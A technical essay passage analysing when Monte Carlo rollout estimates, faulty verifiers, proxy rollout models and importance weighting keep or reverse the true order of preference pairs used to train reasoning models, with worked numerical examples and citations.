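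Ji and colleagues' theory of ratings allows a person's bias to take any strictly increasing form, subject to some regularity conditions, so ratings put any group of samples in the right order in expectation. In their worked example, the average rating is the square of the true reward. A test that counts a success only when two separate continuations both succeed would square success rates in the same way. This keeps the expected order but changes the number of trials needed to detect it. Rates of 0.7 and 0.5 become 0.49 and 0.25, so the gap grows from 0.20 to 0.24. Rates of 0.3 and 0.1 become 0.09 and 0.01, so the gap shrinks from 0.20 to 0.08, which raises Hoeffding's requirement from 75 trials per response to 469.

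The function has to be strictly increasing, because a flat stretch turns different success rates into ties. *OmniVerifier-C1* (Liu, Zhang et al., 2026) calculates this loss for a model that checks generated images against a list of requirements. If the model judges each requirement correctly, a score equal to the share of requirements met ranks every unequal pair correctly. A single verdict that accepts only images meeting all the requirements can only separate perfect images from imperfect ones. With four requirements and all five possible counts equally likely, the paper's formula shows that this verdict orders 40% of unequal pairs correctly and ties the other 60%.

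Developers also apply increasing functions to finished estimates. Xiong and colleagues limit estimated success rates to the range 0.001 to 0.999, then compare their logarithms. Taking logarithms cannot change which estimate is higher. The limits can create ties but cannot reverse the order. They create no ties when each estimate is the fraction of eight rollouts that succeed, since the lowest estimate above zero is then 0.125.

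Averaging after a distortion is less safe, because a distortion that keeps the order of individual success rates can still reverse the order of their averages. Suppose the true ranking is by average success rate across two sampling temperatures. A succeeds 70% of the time at both, and B succeeds 100% of the time at one and 30% at the other, so A leads by 0.70 to 0.65. If the measurement squares each rate before averaging, A scores 0.49 and B scores 0.545, which puts B ahead.

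Aiyer and Shao face this problem when they average over users, so they reduce the distortion first. They transform each user's share of wins so that its expected value is the first d terms of a series for the true difference in usefulness, where d is the number of comparisons per user. The remaining bias shrinks exponentially as d grows, so a number of comparisons per user proportional to log(1/Δ) is enough to bring it below a fixed fraction of the smallest gap, Δ.

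Under bounded bias, the expected value of each estimate is within β of the true success rate. (This β is not the penalty strength in the DPO loss.) As with the bounded scoring errors in *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization*, the expected estimates keep the true order whenever the gap is more than twice the limit, here Δ > 2β. A smaller factor would require more information about the biases, because at Δ = 2β the expected estimates tie if A's is too low by β and B's is too high by β.

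The closest published theorem is in *Nudging Beyond the Comfort Zone* (2026), which describes a training method that samples attempts at a problem under several contexts and shifts each attempt's score by an amount that depends on its context. If the largest difference between two shifts is smaller than the smallest gap between unequal rewards, an attempt with a higher reward always gets a higher score. This condition limits how much the biases differ rather than how large they are, which can be a much weaker requirement. For example, if the biases range from 0.03 to 0.09, then β = 0.09 and the 2β rule guarantees the correct order only for gaps above 0.18, while the rule based on differences guarantees it for every gap above 0.06. The theorem assumes the rewards are known, so it does not cover sampling noise.

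Equal bias is the strongest of these assumptions. Responses that share a bias b also share the distortion m(p) = p + b, and the difference between any two of their biases is zero. Common distortion and bounded bias are both weaker, but neither implies the other. A common distortion preserves the order of responses across every gap in true success rate, but it requires two responses with the same true rate to get the same expected estimate, whatever their text contains. Bounded bias lets the error depend on anything in the response, but it guarantees the order only across wide gaps. For instance, halving is a common distortion, but its bias of −0.35 for A means the 2β rule guarantees the order only for gaps above 0.70.

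Assuming a common distortion is somewhat circular. If the true success rates all differ and the expected estimates are in the right order, some increasing curve always passes through the points, so for such a set the assumption is equivalent to its conclusion. The assumption is useful only when there is a separate reason to believe it, such as knowledge of how the verifier makes mistakes. Ji and colleagues offer a plausible reason in the case of people, that a person's bias should not stop them from recognising the best action in expectation, but they assume this without proving it.

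### Bias and sampling noise together

A rollout from A still scores 0 or 1 when the verifier is faulty, only now it scores 1 with probability p + b_A. Hoeffding's bound therefore applies with the measured gap in place of the true one, as long as the rollouts are independent. Under bounded bias with Δ > 2β, the measured gap is at least Δ − 2β, and

$$\Pr(\text{tie or reversal})\le e^{-K(\Delta-2\beta)^2},\qquad\text{so}\qquad K\ge\frac{\ln(1/\alpha)}{(\Delta-2\beta)^2}$$

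rollouts per response are enough for an error rate of α. The table gives the requirement for Δ = 0.2 and α = 0.05.

| Largest bias β | Smallest possible measured gap | Rollouts per response |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 75 |
| 0.02 | 0.16 | 118 |
| 0.05 | 0.10 | 300 |
| 0.08 | 0.04 | 1,873 |
| 0.09 | 0.02 | 7,490 |
| 0.10 | 0 | no number is enough |

A bias of at most 0.05 can halve the gap, which quadruples the number of rollouts required from 75 to 300. Near β = 0.1, this number grows so fast that reducing the bias is a far better use of effort than drawing more rollouts.

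The same bound follows from an inequality by Grill, Valko and Munos, in *Blazing the trails before beating the path*. Their algorithm plans by sampling possible futures, and each of its estimates μ of a true value v satisfies, with high probability over the rest of the search,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[e^{\lambda(\mu-v)}\big]\le\exp\!\Big(\varepsilon|\lambda|+\frac{\sigma^2\lambda^2}{2}\Big)\quad\text{for every }\lambda.$$

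Here ε limits the bias and σ² limits the random spread. For two independent estimates that satisfy the inequality, the steps used earlier for Hoeffding's bound show that the probability of misordering them is at most exp(−(Δ − 2ε)²/(4σ²)). An average of K rollouts has σ² = 1/(4K), which gives the bound above with ε = β. Grill and colleagues keep the two terms separate because averaging reduces random error but not bias. *Measurable Monte Carlo Search Error Bounds* (2021) also includes a separate bias term in its bound on the probability that another action is better than the recommended one. Computing that term requires an upper limit on the error of the value estimate used where a rollout stops. A developer who labels preference pairs would need a similar limit for the verifier, which rollouts scored by that same verifier cannot provide.

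If A is the better response but B's expected estimate exceeds A's by d, the probability that B fails to lead is at most exp(−Kd²), so the chance of a reversal tends to one as K grows. *Debiasing Evaluations That are Biased by Evaluations* (2020) similarly proves that when course ratings depend on an outcome for the rater, such as a grade, the plain mean does not converge to the course's true quality even with unlimited data, because averaging corrects only for noise.

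The expected order also determines whether a single label is more likely to be right than wrong. If each response gets the same number of independent rollouts, the one with the higher expected estimate is more likely to receive the higher sampled estimate than the lower one, even at K = 1. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025) proves that, under its assumptions, a reward fitted to noisy labels ranks responses correctly in the limit if the better response wins each comparison with probability above one half and the loss belongs to a suitable class. With ties discarded, labels from rollouts satisfy the win-probability condition exactly when the expected order is correct.

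### A verifier that errs equally on both responses

A verifier's false positive rate, f, is the share of failed rollouts that it accepts, and its false negative rate, g, is the share of successful rollouts that it rejects. Both rates depend on what the developer means by success. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) points out that if the developer intends to reward valid reasoning, a right answer reached through flawed steps is a false positive, even though the answer checker compared the answers correctly.

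A rollout from A can score 1 in two ways. It succeeds and the verifier accepts it, with probability p(1 − g), or it fails and the verifier accepts it anyway, with probability (1 − p)f. The measured rate is the sum,

$$p(1-g)+(1-p)f=f+(1-f-g)\,p.$$

*Noise-corrected GRPO* (El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues, 2026) states this formula for a model's success rate on a problem. The paper assumes that f and g can vary between problems but not between responses to the same problem. Under that assumption, the measured success rate is the same linear function of the true rate for every response to a problem, with slope J = 1 − f − g, known as Youden's index. If f + g is below 1, the slope is positive and the order is preserved, whatever the size of the gap between responses. If f + g equals 1, the slope is zero and the verdicts carry no information. If f + g is above 1, the slope is negative and the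 order of every pair is reversed.

With f = 0.1 and g = 0.2, J is 0.7. A's measured success rate is 0.1 + 0.7 · 0.7 = 0.59 and B's is 0.1 + 0.7 · 0.5 = 0.45, so the gap falls from 0.20 to 0.14. The number of rollouts required by Hoeffding's bound rises from 75 to 153, and the number this pair needs rises from 37 to about 75. The largest bias is 0.11, so the 2β rule guarantees the order only for true gaps above 0.22, and this one is 0.20. The order is still guaranteed because A and B share the same error rates.

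Since the gap shrinks by a factor of J, the number of samples needed grows by a factor of 1/J². Wang, Guo and colleagues (2020), in *Policy Learning Using Weak Supervision*, obtain the same factor for reinforcement learning with a noisy two-valued reward. They show that, after a randomly drawn reward is subtracted, the expected noisy reward is J times the true one plus a constant. Their method needs at most on the order of 1/J² times as many samples as learning from the true reward. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) finds the same threshold at J = 0 for reinforcement learning on a verifier's verdicts. Noise mostly slows training when J is above 0, but more computation does not help when J is 0 or below.

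El Mansouri and colleagues estimate the two error rates and correct the training updates for them, which raised accuracy on mathematics tasks by up to 6.7 percentage points. The corresponding correction to an estimated success rate subtracts f and divides by J. This removes the bias but leaves every preference label unchanged, because the response with more accepted rollouts still ranks first.

Two verifiers with the same J can need very different numbers of rollouts. On a hard problem where A succeeds 10% of the time and B 2%, a perfect verifier needs 93 rollouts per response under the Chernoff bound. If the verifier rejects a tenth of successes, the measured rates are 9% and 1.8%, and it needs 104. If it instead accepts a tenth of failures, the rates are 19% and 11.8%. The gap is 7.2 points in both cases, but the second verifier needs 297 rollouts because the failures it accepts outnumber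 the few real successes. On easy problems, where nearly every rollout succeeds, false negatives raise the number of rollouts more than false positives do.

### Error rates that depend on the response

Now suppose the verifier makes no errors on A's rollouts but accepts half of B's failures. A's measured success rate is still 0.70, but B's rises to 0.50 + 0.50 · 0.50 = 0.75, so B now ranks above A. With eight rollouts from each response, B leads in 48% of batches and A in 31%. B leads in about 72% of batches with 75 rollouts, 91% with 300 and 99% with 1,000. A developer who went from eight rollouts to 1,000 to stabilize the labels would therefore get stable labels that are almost all wrong.

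Suppose response A has true success rate p and response B has a lower rate q, with Δ = p − q. The error rate needed to reverse their order depends on p and q. If the only errors are false positives on B, the order reverses once the false positive rate exceeds Δ/(1 − q). If the only errors are false negatives on A, it reverses once the false negative rate exceeds Δ/p.

| True success rates of A and B | False-positive rate on B that reverses the order | False-negative rate on A that reverses the order |
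|---|---|---|
| 70% and 50% | above 40% | above 29% |
| 55% and 50% | above 10% | above 9% |
| 10% and 2% | above 8% | above 80% |

On the hard problem, the verifier could reject three quarters of A's successes without reversing the order, but accepting a tenth of B's failures would reverse it. Most rollouts on this problem fail, so even a small false-positive rate gives B more false successes than real ones.

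An average over all rollouts does not reveal the problem. When the verifier accepts half of B's failures and makes no other mistake, it judges 87.5% of the rollouts from the two responses correctly. Across both responses, it accepts 31% of failures and rejects no successes, so J is 0.69. This is almost the same as the 0.70 for the shared errors above, which preserved the order.

We should expect a fixed program's errors to depend on the response. El Mansouri and colleagues model each error as an independent coin toss, but an answer checker returns the same result every time it is given the same answer. B's false-positive rate is therefore the share of its failed continuations that end in a wrong answer the checker accepts. Two responses that lead to different mistakes will usually have different rates. False negatives can also depend on the response. If A's continuations tend to end in an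 unsimplified fraction and the checker rejects 40% of these correct answers, A's measured success rate falls to 0.42, below B's.

*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) examines a weak test suite for code that separated right from wrong programs on average, with J well above 0. Performance on held-out tests stayed within a margin fixed before the experiment. But close to half of the reward that leaked through the weak tests went to programs with real bugs, and it was concentrated on predictable tasks. Three unrelated model architectures produced the same characteristic wrong outputs before any training. The experiment did not label preference pairs, but this pattern of errors is the kind that reverses them, because a response that leads towards a bug the tests accept gains successes that a response leading towards a bug they reject does not.

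Persuasive wrong answers are a bigger problem for rollouts than for single answers. El Mansouri and colleagues cite work in which language models used as judges accepted incorrect solutions because of stock phrases that promise step-by-step reasoning. If B contains such a phrase, fresh continuations share the fault, because the judge reads B together with each continuation. A checker that extracts and compares only the final answer avoids this problem, though it still makes errors caused by answer formats.

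Training studies support this. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) examines verifiers that wrongly accept answers with a certain trigger word, or numbers within a certain range of the correct one. The verifier's average error rate was a poor predictor of the training outcome. With trigger words, the outcome depended on how often the behaviour associated with the word appeared at the start and how well that behaviour matched the true reward. With numbers, accepting a range on only one side of the correct answer did more damage than accepting a symmetric range.

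### Testing the conditions

To test for equal bias, a developer needs a trusted verifier, such as a careful human reader or a much stricter set of tests, for at least a sample of pairs. Scoring the same rollouts with both verifiers reduces the number needed, because only the rollouts on which they disagree contribute to the bias. If they disagree on 5% of rollouts, about 960 rollouts per response are enough to estimate the difference between the two biases to within 0.02, with 95% confidence. Using separate rollouts for each verifier could require up to about 9,600 per response for each verifier to reach the same precision.

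*Where the Verifier Fails* (2026) audits answer checkers without a trusted verifier by constructing cases whose correct verdict is known. It rewrites a correct answer without changing its meaning, so a rejection must be a false negative. It also makes changes that alter the meaning, so an acceptance must be a false positive. The audit covers four checkers and 307,420 verdicts and reports the errors separately for each type of change. This breakdown helps with ordering because a developer can see which answer forms A's and B's continuations tend to produce and check whether their error rates differ. However, the method tests how answers are handled and cannot show whether persuasive text misleads a judge.

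If the same distortion applies to all responses, those with equal true success rates should have equal expected estimates. One can test this by plotting measured against trusted rates for many responses and comparing the curves for long and short responses, for different answer formats, and for responses with and without confident phrasing. If one group's curve lies above another's, the measurement favours that group. A high overall rank correlation is weak evidence here, since pairs whose true rates are far apart can produce it even when most pairs with close rates are in the wrong order.

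Bounded bias is the hardest condition to confirm because it is a claim about the worst case, which a sample may miss. If a developer checks 300 randomly chosen responses and finds none with a bias above β, then with 95% confidence at most about 1% of responses exceed that limit. For a random pair, the chance that at least one response exceeds it is then at most about 2%. This result allows some exceptions, unlike the original condition, and applies only to responses from the same source as those checked. Preference training changes what the model writes, so a limit measured before training may not hold afterward.

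## When a different model completes the responses

Developers often generate rollouts with a smaller model than the one in training to save computation, or with a stronger one because the model in training rarely solves the problem. Either choice can reverse the order of two responses and so produce an incorrect label, even when the verifier judges every rollout correctly.

### Three meanings of a better step

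A developer who compares reasoning steps may want to know how often the model in training will succeed after each step, how often a stronger model would succeed, or whether the step is logically correct. These three criteria can each rank the steps differently. For example, a problem might have three candidate first steps. One starts a short solution that depends on a difficult idea, another starts a long solution made of routine steps, and the third starts the long solution with an arithmetic error that a model sometimes notices and fixes.

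| Candidate step | Weak model succeeds | Strong model succeeds | Logically correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short, difficult route | 20% | 90% | yes |
| Long, routine route | 50% | 70% | yes |
| Long route with a slip | 40% | 60% | no |

If the weak model is being trained and also generates the rollouts, the estimated success rates are unbiased for the weak model. They are misleading for the strong model, which does best on the route where the weak model does worst. They are also misleading about which reasoning is valid, because they rank the response with the slip above the valid short route.

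Sun, Du and colleagues (2025), in *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model*, sampled rollouts after each of 1,000 hand-labelled steps. Some of the steps labelled wrong still led to at least one right answer, because the rollout model corrected the mistake.

A right answer can also come after reasoning that doesn't support it. In *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning*, Bachmann, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured success rates at successive points in a solution, with 128 rollouts at each point. In some correct solutions the rate stayed near zero until just before the answer, then jumped, which they attribute almost entirely to guessing. This happened in 20% of Qwen2.5-1.5B's correct solutions to problems from AIME, an American school competition, and in none of the larger Qwen3-32B's.

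How a model continues a response also matters. *Reasoning that Travels* (2026) gives models partial solutions written by other models. How much these help depends on the receiving model's competence, the kind of answer the task requires, and whether the model may keep reasoning or must answer at once. On AIME, models forced to answer at once gained little until they had seen most of the solution. A description of the target model therefore has to include its instructions and sampling settings.

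### How two models reverse the order

The strong model does better than the weak one on both valid routes, but their success rates put the routes in opposite orders. This can happen even if the strong model is better at every step. Suppose the short route has one hard step, which the strong model gets right 90% of the time and the weak model 20%. The long route has ten routine steps. If the strong model gets each one right 96.5% of the time and the weak model 93.3%, they finish the route about 70% and 50% of the time. The weak model's success rate is then about 20 percentage points lower than the strong model's on the long route, but 70 points lower on the short one.

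Suppose a developer trains the weak model and uses the strong one for rollouts. The estimates are too high by 0.7 for the short route and by 0.2 for the long one. This difference of 0.5 exceeds the weak model's true gap of 0.3, so it reverses the order. With eight rollouts from each route, the long route correctly leads in only 8% of batches. With 100 from each, Hoeffding's bound limits this to less than 2%. If the developer instead trains the strong model and uses the weak one for rollouts, the short route correctly leads in 6% of batches with eight rollouts from each route, and in at most 0.3% with 64.

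A cheap rollout model is safe for labelling if, for every pair of candidates A and B that the developer compares,

$$\operatorname{sign}\big[p_{\text{roll}}(A)-p_{\text{roll}}(B)\big]=\operatorname{sign}\big[p_{\text{target}}(A)-p_{\text{target}}(B)\big].$$

p_roll and p_target are the success rates under the rollout model and the target model. The two rates can be far apart, and the condition has to hold only for candidates that the developer compares, usually continuations of the same prefix. It is plausible when one candidate contains an error that neither model can repair, but much less so when one candidate is shorter but harder than another, or when one relies on a technique that only one model can use.

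To make the models more similar, Xiong and colleagues fine-tune a 1.5-billion-parameter rollout model on the same worked solutions as the models they train. For AIME and the graduate-level science questions in GPQA, the small model was too weak, so they used the base model itself. Similar training makes the models more likely to agree but does not guarantee it.

There is some evidence that models of different strength benefit from the same text. Bachmann and colleagues found that as little as the first 20% of a stronger model's solution helped weaker models solve problems they had previously failed. Even Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, gained from the reasoning of GPT-OSS-20B. But these tests compare an opening with no opening, and two models can both gain from each of two openings while differing in which one helps them more.

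Sun and colleagues average the estimates of two rollout models because models differ in ability and bias. The average is an unbiased estimate of the success rate when a coin toss decides which model continues the response. For the two valid routes above, an equal mixture of the strong and weak models gives 55% for the short route and 60% for the long one. The short route leads only when the strong model's share exceeds 60%, so averaging does not settle which model's success the label should measure.

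Some developers deliberately choose a different model. *Rewarding Progress* (2024) recommends judging each step by its advantage, which is how much the step changes the success rate of a separate "prover" model. In reinforcement learning, the paper adds α times this advantage to the base model's own success rate. If the weak model is the base and the strong one is the prover, the short route's score minus the long route's is −0.3 + 0.2α, so the short route scores higher when α exceeds 1.5. The combined score no longer estimates the weak model's own success rate, but it may be better for training because it rewards a route the weak model has yet to master.

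### Reweighting the rollouts

Importance weighting uses rollouts from one model to estimate the success rate of another. It multiplies each result by the ratio of the probabilities that the two models give to the continuation:

$$\hat p=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{\pi_{\text{target}}(c_k)}{\pi_{\text{roll}}(c_k)}\,V(c_k),\qquad c_k\sim\pi_{\text{roll}}.$$

The expected value of the estimate is a sum over all continuations, each multiplied by its probability under the rollout model. That probability cancels the denominator of the importance weight and leaves the target model's success rate, so the estimate is unbiased. This requires the rollout model to give some probability to every successful continuation the target model might write. Common sampling settings that exclude unlikely tokens can break this requirement.

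Suppose the strong model is the target, the weak model is the rollout model, and all successes on the same route have equal weight. Each success then counts as 0.9/0.2 = 4.5 on the short route and 0.7/0.5 = 1.4 on the long route. The estimates average 0.9 for the short route and 0.7 for the long route, which is the right order.

However, these estimates are much noisier than plain success shares. With one rollout from each route, the short route leads 20% of the time and the long route 40%, although the short route has the higher expected estimate. With equal numbers of unweighted rollouts, the route with the lower expected estimate cannot lead more often. With eight rollouts each, the short route leads in 61% of batches, compared with 76% if the strong model writes the rollouts. By the formula 2.7v/Δ², a 5% chance of ranking the routes wrongly requires about 250 weighted rollouts per route,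 compared with about 20 written by the strong model.

Longer texts make this worse because the weight is a product of one ratio per token. Each ratio averages 1 under the rollout model. If the ratios are independent and their average square is 1.01, the average square of the weight after 1,000 tokens is 1.01 to the power of 1,000, or about 21,000. Nearly all rollouts then have weights close to zero, and a few determine the estimate.

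Other ways of weighting rollouts do not correct for the change of model. Sun and colleagues weight each rollout in the success rate by the logarithm of its perplexity, a measure of how unexpected its text is to the model that wrote it. They argue that this removes the chance error that comes from having few rollouts. But the rollouts are still a random sample, and the weights add a bias. Suppose the log perplexity is 0.2 for each of A's successes and 0.4 for each of its failures. If five of A's eight rollouts succeed, its estimate is 1.0/(1.0 + 1.2) = 0.45. If four of B's eight rollouts succeed and all eight have the same perplexity, B's estimate is 0.50, so B ranks above A despite having fewer successes.

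### Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo

Sequential Monte Carlo reduces the spread of the weights by shifting computation partway through the rollouts to those that look most useful. The "twisted" version selects them using a learned critic, a function ψ that estimates a partial solution's chance of eventual success. *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues, 2024) sets out the method for language models. It estimates one response's success rate as follows.

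1. Start K copies of the response, called particles, and set the critic's starting value ψ₀ to 1.
2. Extend each particle by one step sampled from the rollout model.
3. Give each particle an incremental weight,
$$w_t=\frac{\pi_{\text{target}}(s_t\mid s_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{roll}}(s_t\mid s_{<t})}\cdot\frac{\psi_t}{\psi_{t-1}},$$
where s_t is the new step and s_{<t} is everything before it. The first ratio corrects for the different rollout model, and the second rises when the step improves the critic's forecast. At the final step, the verifier's 0 or 1 replaces ψ_t.
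4. Record the average weight, then draw K particles with replacement, each with probability proportional to its weight. Promising particles multiply and poor ones tend to disappear.
5. Repeat until the solutions end. The estimated success rate is the product of the recorded averages.

Suppose there are four particles and the rollout model is the target model, so the first ratio is always 1. After one step, the critic gives the particles 0.8, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.2, so the average weight is 0.5. Suppose all four draws then pick a particle with 0.8, and three of the four finish correctly. Each success has a final weight of 1/0.8 = 1.25, so the final average is 3 · 1.25/4 = 0.94 and the estimate is 0.5 · 0.94 = 0.47. This is lower than the 75% success rate among the particles because the method had selected particles that were more likely to succeed.

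The estimate is unbiased because the two effects of resampling cancel. The expected number of copies of a particle is its weight w divided by the average weight. The final product multiplies those copies by the same average, which restores w. Zhao and colleagues show that this holds for any critic and any rollout model, as long as both leave some chance for every path by which the target model could succeed. If the critic's values in the example were swapped, most particles would be copies of poor prefixes, and a rare success from a good prefix would count as 1/0.2 = 5. The estimate would have the same mean but a much larger spread.

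The best possible critic is the target model's true success rate from each partial solution. A developer who knew this rate would not need rollouts, so in practice the critic approximates it. *Step-by-Step Reasoning for Math Problems via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo (2024)* applies the method to checking mathematics and learns its guidance without human labels. The paper also notes that steps vary in length, which makes it harder to run the particles in parallel.

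Without resampling, the critic has no effect, because the product of its ratios along a rollout is (ψ₁/1)(ψ₂/ψ₁)⋯(V/ψ_{T−1}) = V, which leaves plain importance weighting. This applies to the equations in Xiong and colleagues' paper, which multiply each particle's weights together without a resampling step.

Their equations also differ from the unbiased version in ways that could change the order. They keep the critic's value for the finished solution in the last weight, so a correct solution counts for more if the critic gives it a higher value. They also include the candidate step's own probability ratio in its weight. Suppose two candidates have success rates of 0.7 and 0.5, and the base model is half as likely as the rollout model to write the better one but equally likely to write the other. The weighted estimates then average 0.35 and 0.5, which reverses the order. Finally, they define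 the target success rate under the rollout model, while the ratios correct towards the base model.

These problems shrink when the two models are nearly the same and the critic gives finished correct solutions nearly equal values. Xiong and colleagues note that the correction terms are then mild and the final verdict mostly determines the estimate, which is close to the plain success share. The labels then depend mostly on the agreement between the models and very little on the weighting.

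### How corrections to the weights affect the order

Developers often cap large importance weights to make an estimate less noisy. A cap lowers some estimates more than others, so it can undo the correction. In the example with the strong target and weak rollouts, a cap of 2 reduces the short route's average estimate from 0.9 to 0.4 and leaves the long route's at 0.7. The short route stays ahead only if the cap is above 3.5.

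Limiting the finished estimate is safer because, within a batch, it can create ties but not reversals. The upper limit matters more with weighted rollouts, whose estimates can exceed 1. For example, two successes in eight rollouts on the short route give an estimate of 2 · 4.5/8 = 1.125. With the limits that Xiong and colleagues use, the estimates from eight rollouts average 0.685 for the short route and 0.686 for the long one, so the expected gap of 0.2 between the routes disappears.

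Another common way to control the noise is to divide by the sum of the weights instead of by K. Zhao and colleagues note that these self-normalised estimates are biased. With one rollout, the weight cancels completely, so the estimates average 0.2 and 0.5, the weak model's success rates. With eight rollouts, they average about 0.75 and 0.68, in the right order with a gap of 0.07. The bias disappears as K grows.

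Resampling makes the particles dependent, as in a tree search, so Hoeffding's bound for independent rollouts no longer applies. Each candidate also needs its own run, because resampling in a shared run can delete a candidate before it has produced a result.

### The Q-value ranking theorem

A process reward model scores the individual steps of a solution. Li and Li (2024), in *Process Reward Model with Q-Value Rankings*, prove a theorem about the order these scores should follow. They define a step's Q-value as the log odds of eventual success after it, so Q-values rank steps in exactly the same order as success rates.

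The theorem concerns an ideal optimal policy, meaning the best possible model for the task, and assumes two things about it. From a correct partial solution, its next step is far more likely to be correct than wrong. And it is more likely to reach the right answer from a correct partial solution than from a wrong one. The theorem concludes that success rates rise with each further correct step and fall with each further wrong one:

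$$Q(c_{i+1})>Q(c_i)>Q_0\gg Q(w_j)>Q(w_{j+1})\quad\text{for all }i\text{ and }j.$$

Q₀ is the value before the first step, cᵢ is the i-th correct step, and wⱼ is the j-th wrong one.

The proof splits a solution's present success rate by whether the solution is correct or wrong at some later step. Let C be the chance of success if it is correct at that step, and W the chance if it is wrong. If a solution that is correct now has probability r of still being correct then, its present success rate is rC + (1 − r)W. Subtracting this from C leaves (1 − r)(C − W), which is positive because C exceeds W. A later correct step therefore has a higher success rate than an earlier correct one. The same argument applies to wrong steps, with r as the probability of recovery.

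This also gives the size of the jumps. With r = 0.9, C = 0.8 and W = 0.2, the success rate starts at 0.74. A correct first step raises it by 0.06 and a wrong one lowers it by 0.54. On a harder problem with r = 0.4, it starts at 0.44, and a correct step raises it by 0.36 while a wrong one lowers it by 0.24. The large drop in the theorem therefore depends on the assumption that wrong steps are rare.

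The proof has a gap because it uses one number, C, for every correct partial solution. Suppose the strong model in the table starts with the short route 45% of the time, the long route 45% and the slip 10%. Its success rate before the first step is 0.45 · 0.9 + 0.45 · 0.7 + 0.1 · 0.6 = 0.78. The long route is correct, yet taking it lowers the rate to 0.70. Both assumptions still hold, since 90% of first steps are correct and each correct route has a higher success rate than the slip. The theorem is true for the average success rate after a correct step, which is 0.80 here, but it can fail for an individual correct step.

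A strict fall in value across the wrong steps also requires a definition under which a wrong solution can become correct again. If a solution counts as wrong from its first error onwards, the probability of recovery in the proof is zero, and the proof gives all the wrong steps equal values.

For preference pairs, the theorem adds little to its own assumptions. It ranks successive steps of one solution, but a pair usually contains alternative steps from the same point. If one step is correct and the other wrong, their order already follows from the assumption about reaching the right answer. If both are correct, the theorem does not apply. That assumption can also fail for a rollout model, which is not an ideal policy. The weak model in the table, for example, succeeds more often after the slip than on the valid short route.

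Li and Li tested the assumptions with Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct in place of the ideal policy. They took 128 correct and 128 incorrect solutions and sampled 32 completions after each step. Estimated success was generally above 50% after correct steps and below 15% after wrong ones, and the averages rose and fell roughly as the theorem predicts. But they treated every partial solution from a rejected answer as wrong, and they labelled the sampled next steps automatically using another model's completions. The test is therefore stronger evidence that estimated success broadly separates right solutions from wrong ones than that it orders individual steps correctly.

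Bachmann and colleagues prove that, for any model, the average success rate rises along solutions that end in the right answer, without assuming anything about whether the steps are correct. Let S be the success rate at some point in a randomly sampled solution, and S₀ the rate at the start. Restricting the average to successful solutions weights each solution by S, so the average becomes E[S²]/S₀. Over all solutions, the mean of S stays at S₀ and its variance never shrinks as the text continues, so E[S²] never falls.

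Individual solutions are much less orderly. In the same study, the success rate rose throughout in only 15% to 45% of correct AIME solutions, depending on the model. Sharp drops appeared in 41% of Qwen3-0.6B's solutions, often where the model pursued an unproductive approach. The study did not label every step for correctness, so some of these drops may follow real errors. Still, they show that a correct final answer is poor evidence that each step improved the model's chances.

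The theorem still led to a useful training method. Li and Li trained a scorer to follow the ranking and used it to choose among 128 solutions by Llama-3-70B-Instruct. The scorer picked a correct solution for 51.4% of problems from the MATH benchmark, compared with 39.8% for a scorer that classified steps separately. Their best loss leaves out the order among wrong steps. When they included that order, accuracy on solutions by another model, MetaMath-Mistral-7B, fell from 44.6% to 40.2%. They attribute the drop to noisy labels for the later steps.

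### When one success is enough

Many datasets for process reward models, including the one that Li and Li use for training, label a step correct if at least one of its K rollouts succeeds, rather than recording the share that succeed. For a success rate p, this happens with probability 1 − (1 − p)^K, which increases with p, so the expected labels are always in the right order. But as K grows, the probability approaches 1 for every response that can succeed, and their labels become equal.

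The table shows how often the better response A leads and how often the labels tie. In the remaining cases, B leads.

| Rollouts per response | A leads, rates 70% and 50% | Tie, rates 70% and 50% | A leads, rates 10% and 2% | Tie, rates 10% and 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35.0% | 50.0% | 9.8% | 88.4% |
| 4 | 6.2% | 93.0% | 31.7% | 63.2% |
| 8 | 0.4% | 99.6% | 48.5% | 45.1% |
| 16 | under 0.1% | over 99.9% | 59.0% | 35.9% |
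| 64 | under 0.1% | over 99.9% | 27.4% | 72.5% |

When A's success rate is 70% and B's is 50%, the success share over eight rollouts puts A ahead of B in 72% of batches, compared with 0.4% for the at-least-one label. On the hard problem, extra rollouts help the at-least-one label at first, because most ties with few rollouts occur when both responses fail every time. Ties become more common again once both responses usually have at least one success.

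More rollouts also make the label a worse test of logical correctness. If a model repairs a certain wrong step 10% of the time, that step has a 57% chance of being labelled correct with eight rollouts and a 97% chance with 32. Sun and colleagues avoid this by dividing the estimated success rate after a step by the rate from the start of the problem, and accepting the step if the ratio exceeds 0.5. The resulting label keeps some information about the rate, but it still depends on the rollout model. In the two-route example, if the weak model solves the problem from scratch 45% of the time, the valid short route fails with a ratio of 0.44, while the slip passes with a ratio of 0.89.

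The at-least-one label can also hide a difference between rollout models. In one analysis, Xiong and colleagues define a partial solution as survivable if at least one of many rollouts from the base model succeeds, and check whether a faster model's rollouts produce the same label. With 64 rollouts from each route, both valid routes would almost always get the survivable label from either the weak or the strong model, even though the two models' success rates rank the routes in opposite orders.

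## Margins, ties and the selection of pairs

A developer can discard pairs whose estimates differ by less than a set margin instead of drawing more rollouts. *Towards Stepwise Domain Knowledge-Driven Reasoning Optimization and Reflection Improvement* (2025) applies a margin to reasoning steps valued by a tree search, because the reliability of those values depends on how thorough the search was. A wider gap is stronger evidence that the ordering is correct, but how well a margin keeps misordered pairs out of the training data also depends on which pairs are being filtered.

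### What a margin limits

In the running example, response A succeeds 70% of the time and response B 50%. With eight rollouts per response, B leads in 13.7% of batches and the two tie in 14.3%. Settling ties by coin toss would make 20.8% of the labels wrong. Dropping ties leaves a label in 85.7% of batches, and 16.0% of those labels are wrong.

Dropping ties amounts to a margin of 0.125, or one success in eight. With a larger margin m, a wrong label requires B to lead by at least m, and the steps that gave Hoeffding's bound now give

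$$\Pr(\text{kept and reversed})\le e^{-K(\Delta+m)^2}.$$

For a margin of 0.5 this is 2.0%, and the exact figure is 0.4%.

The bound covers one pair before anyone has sampled from it. The quality of the training set depends on a different quantity, the share of kept pairs that are reversed:

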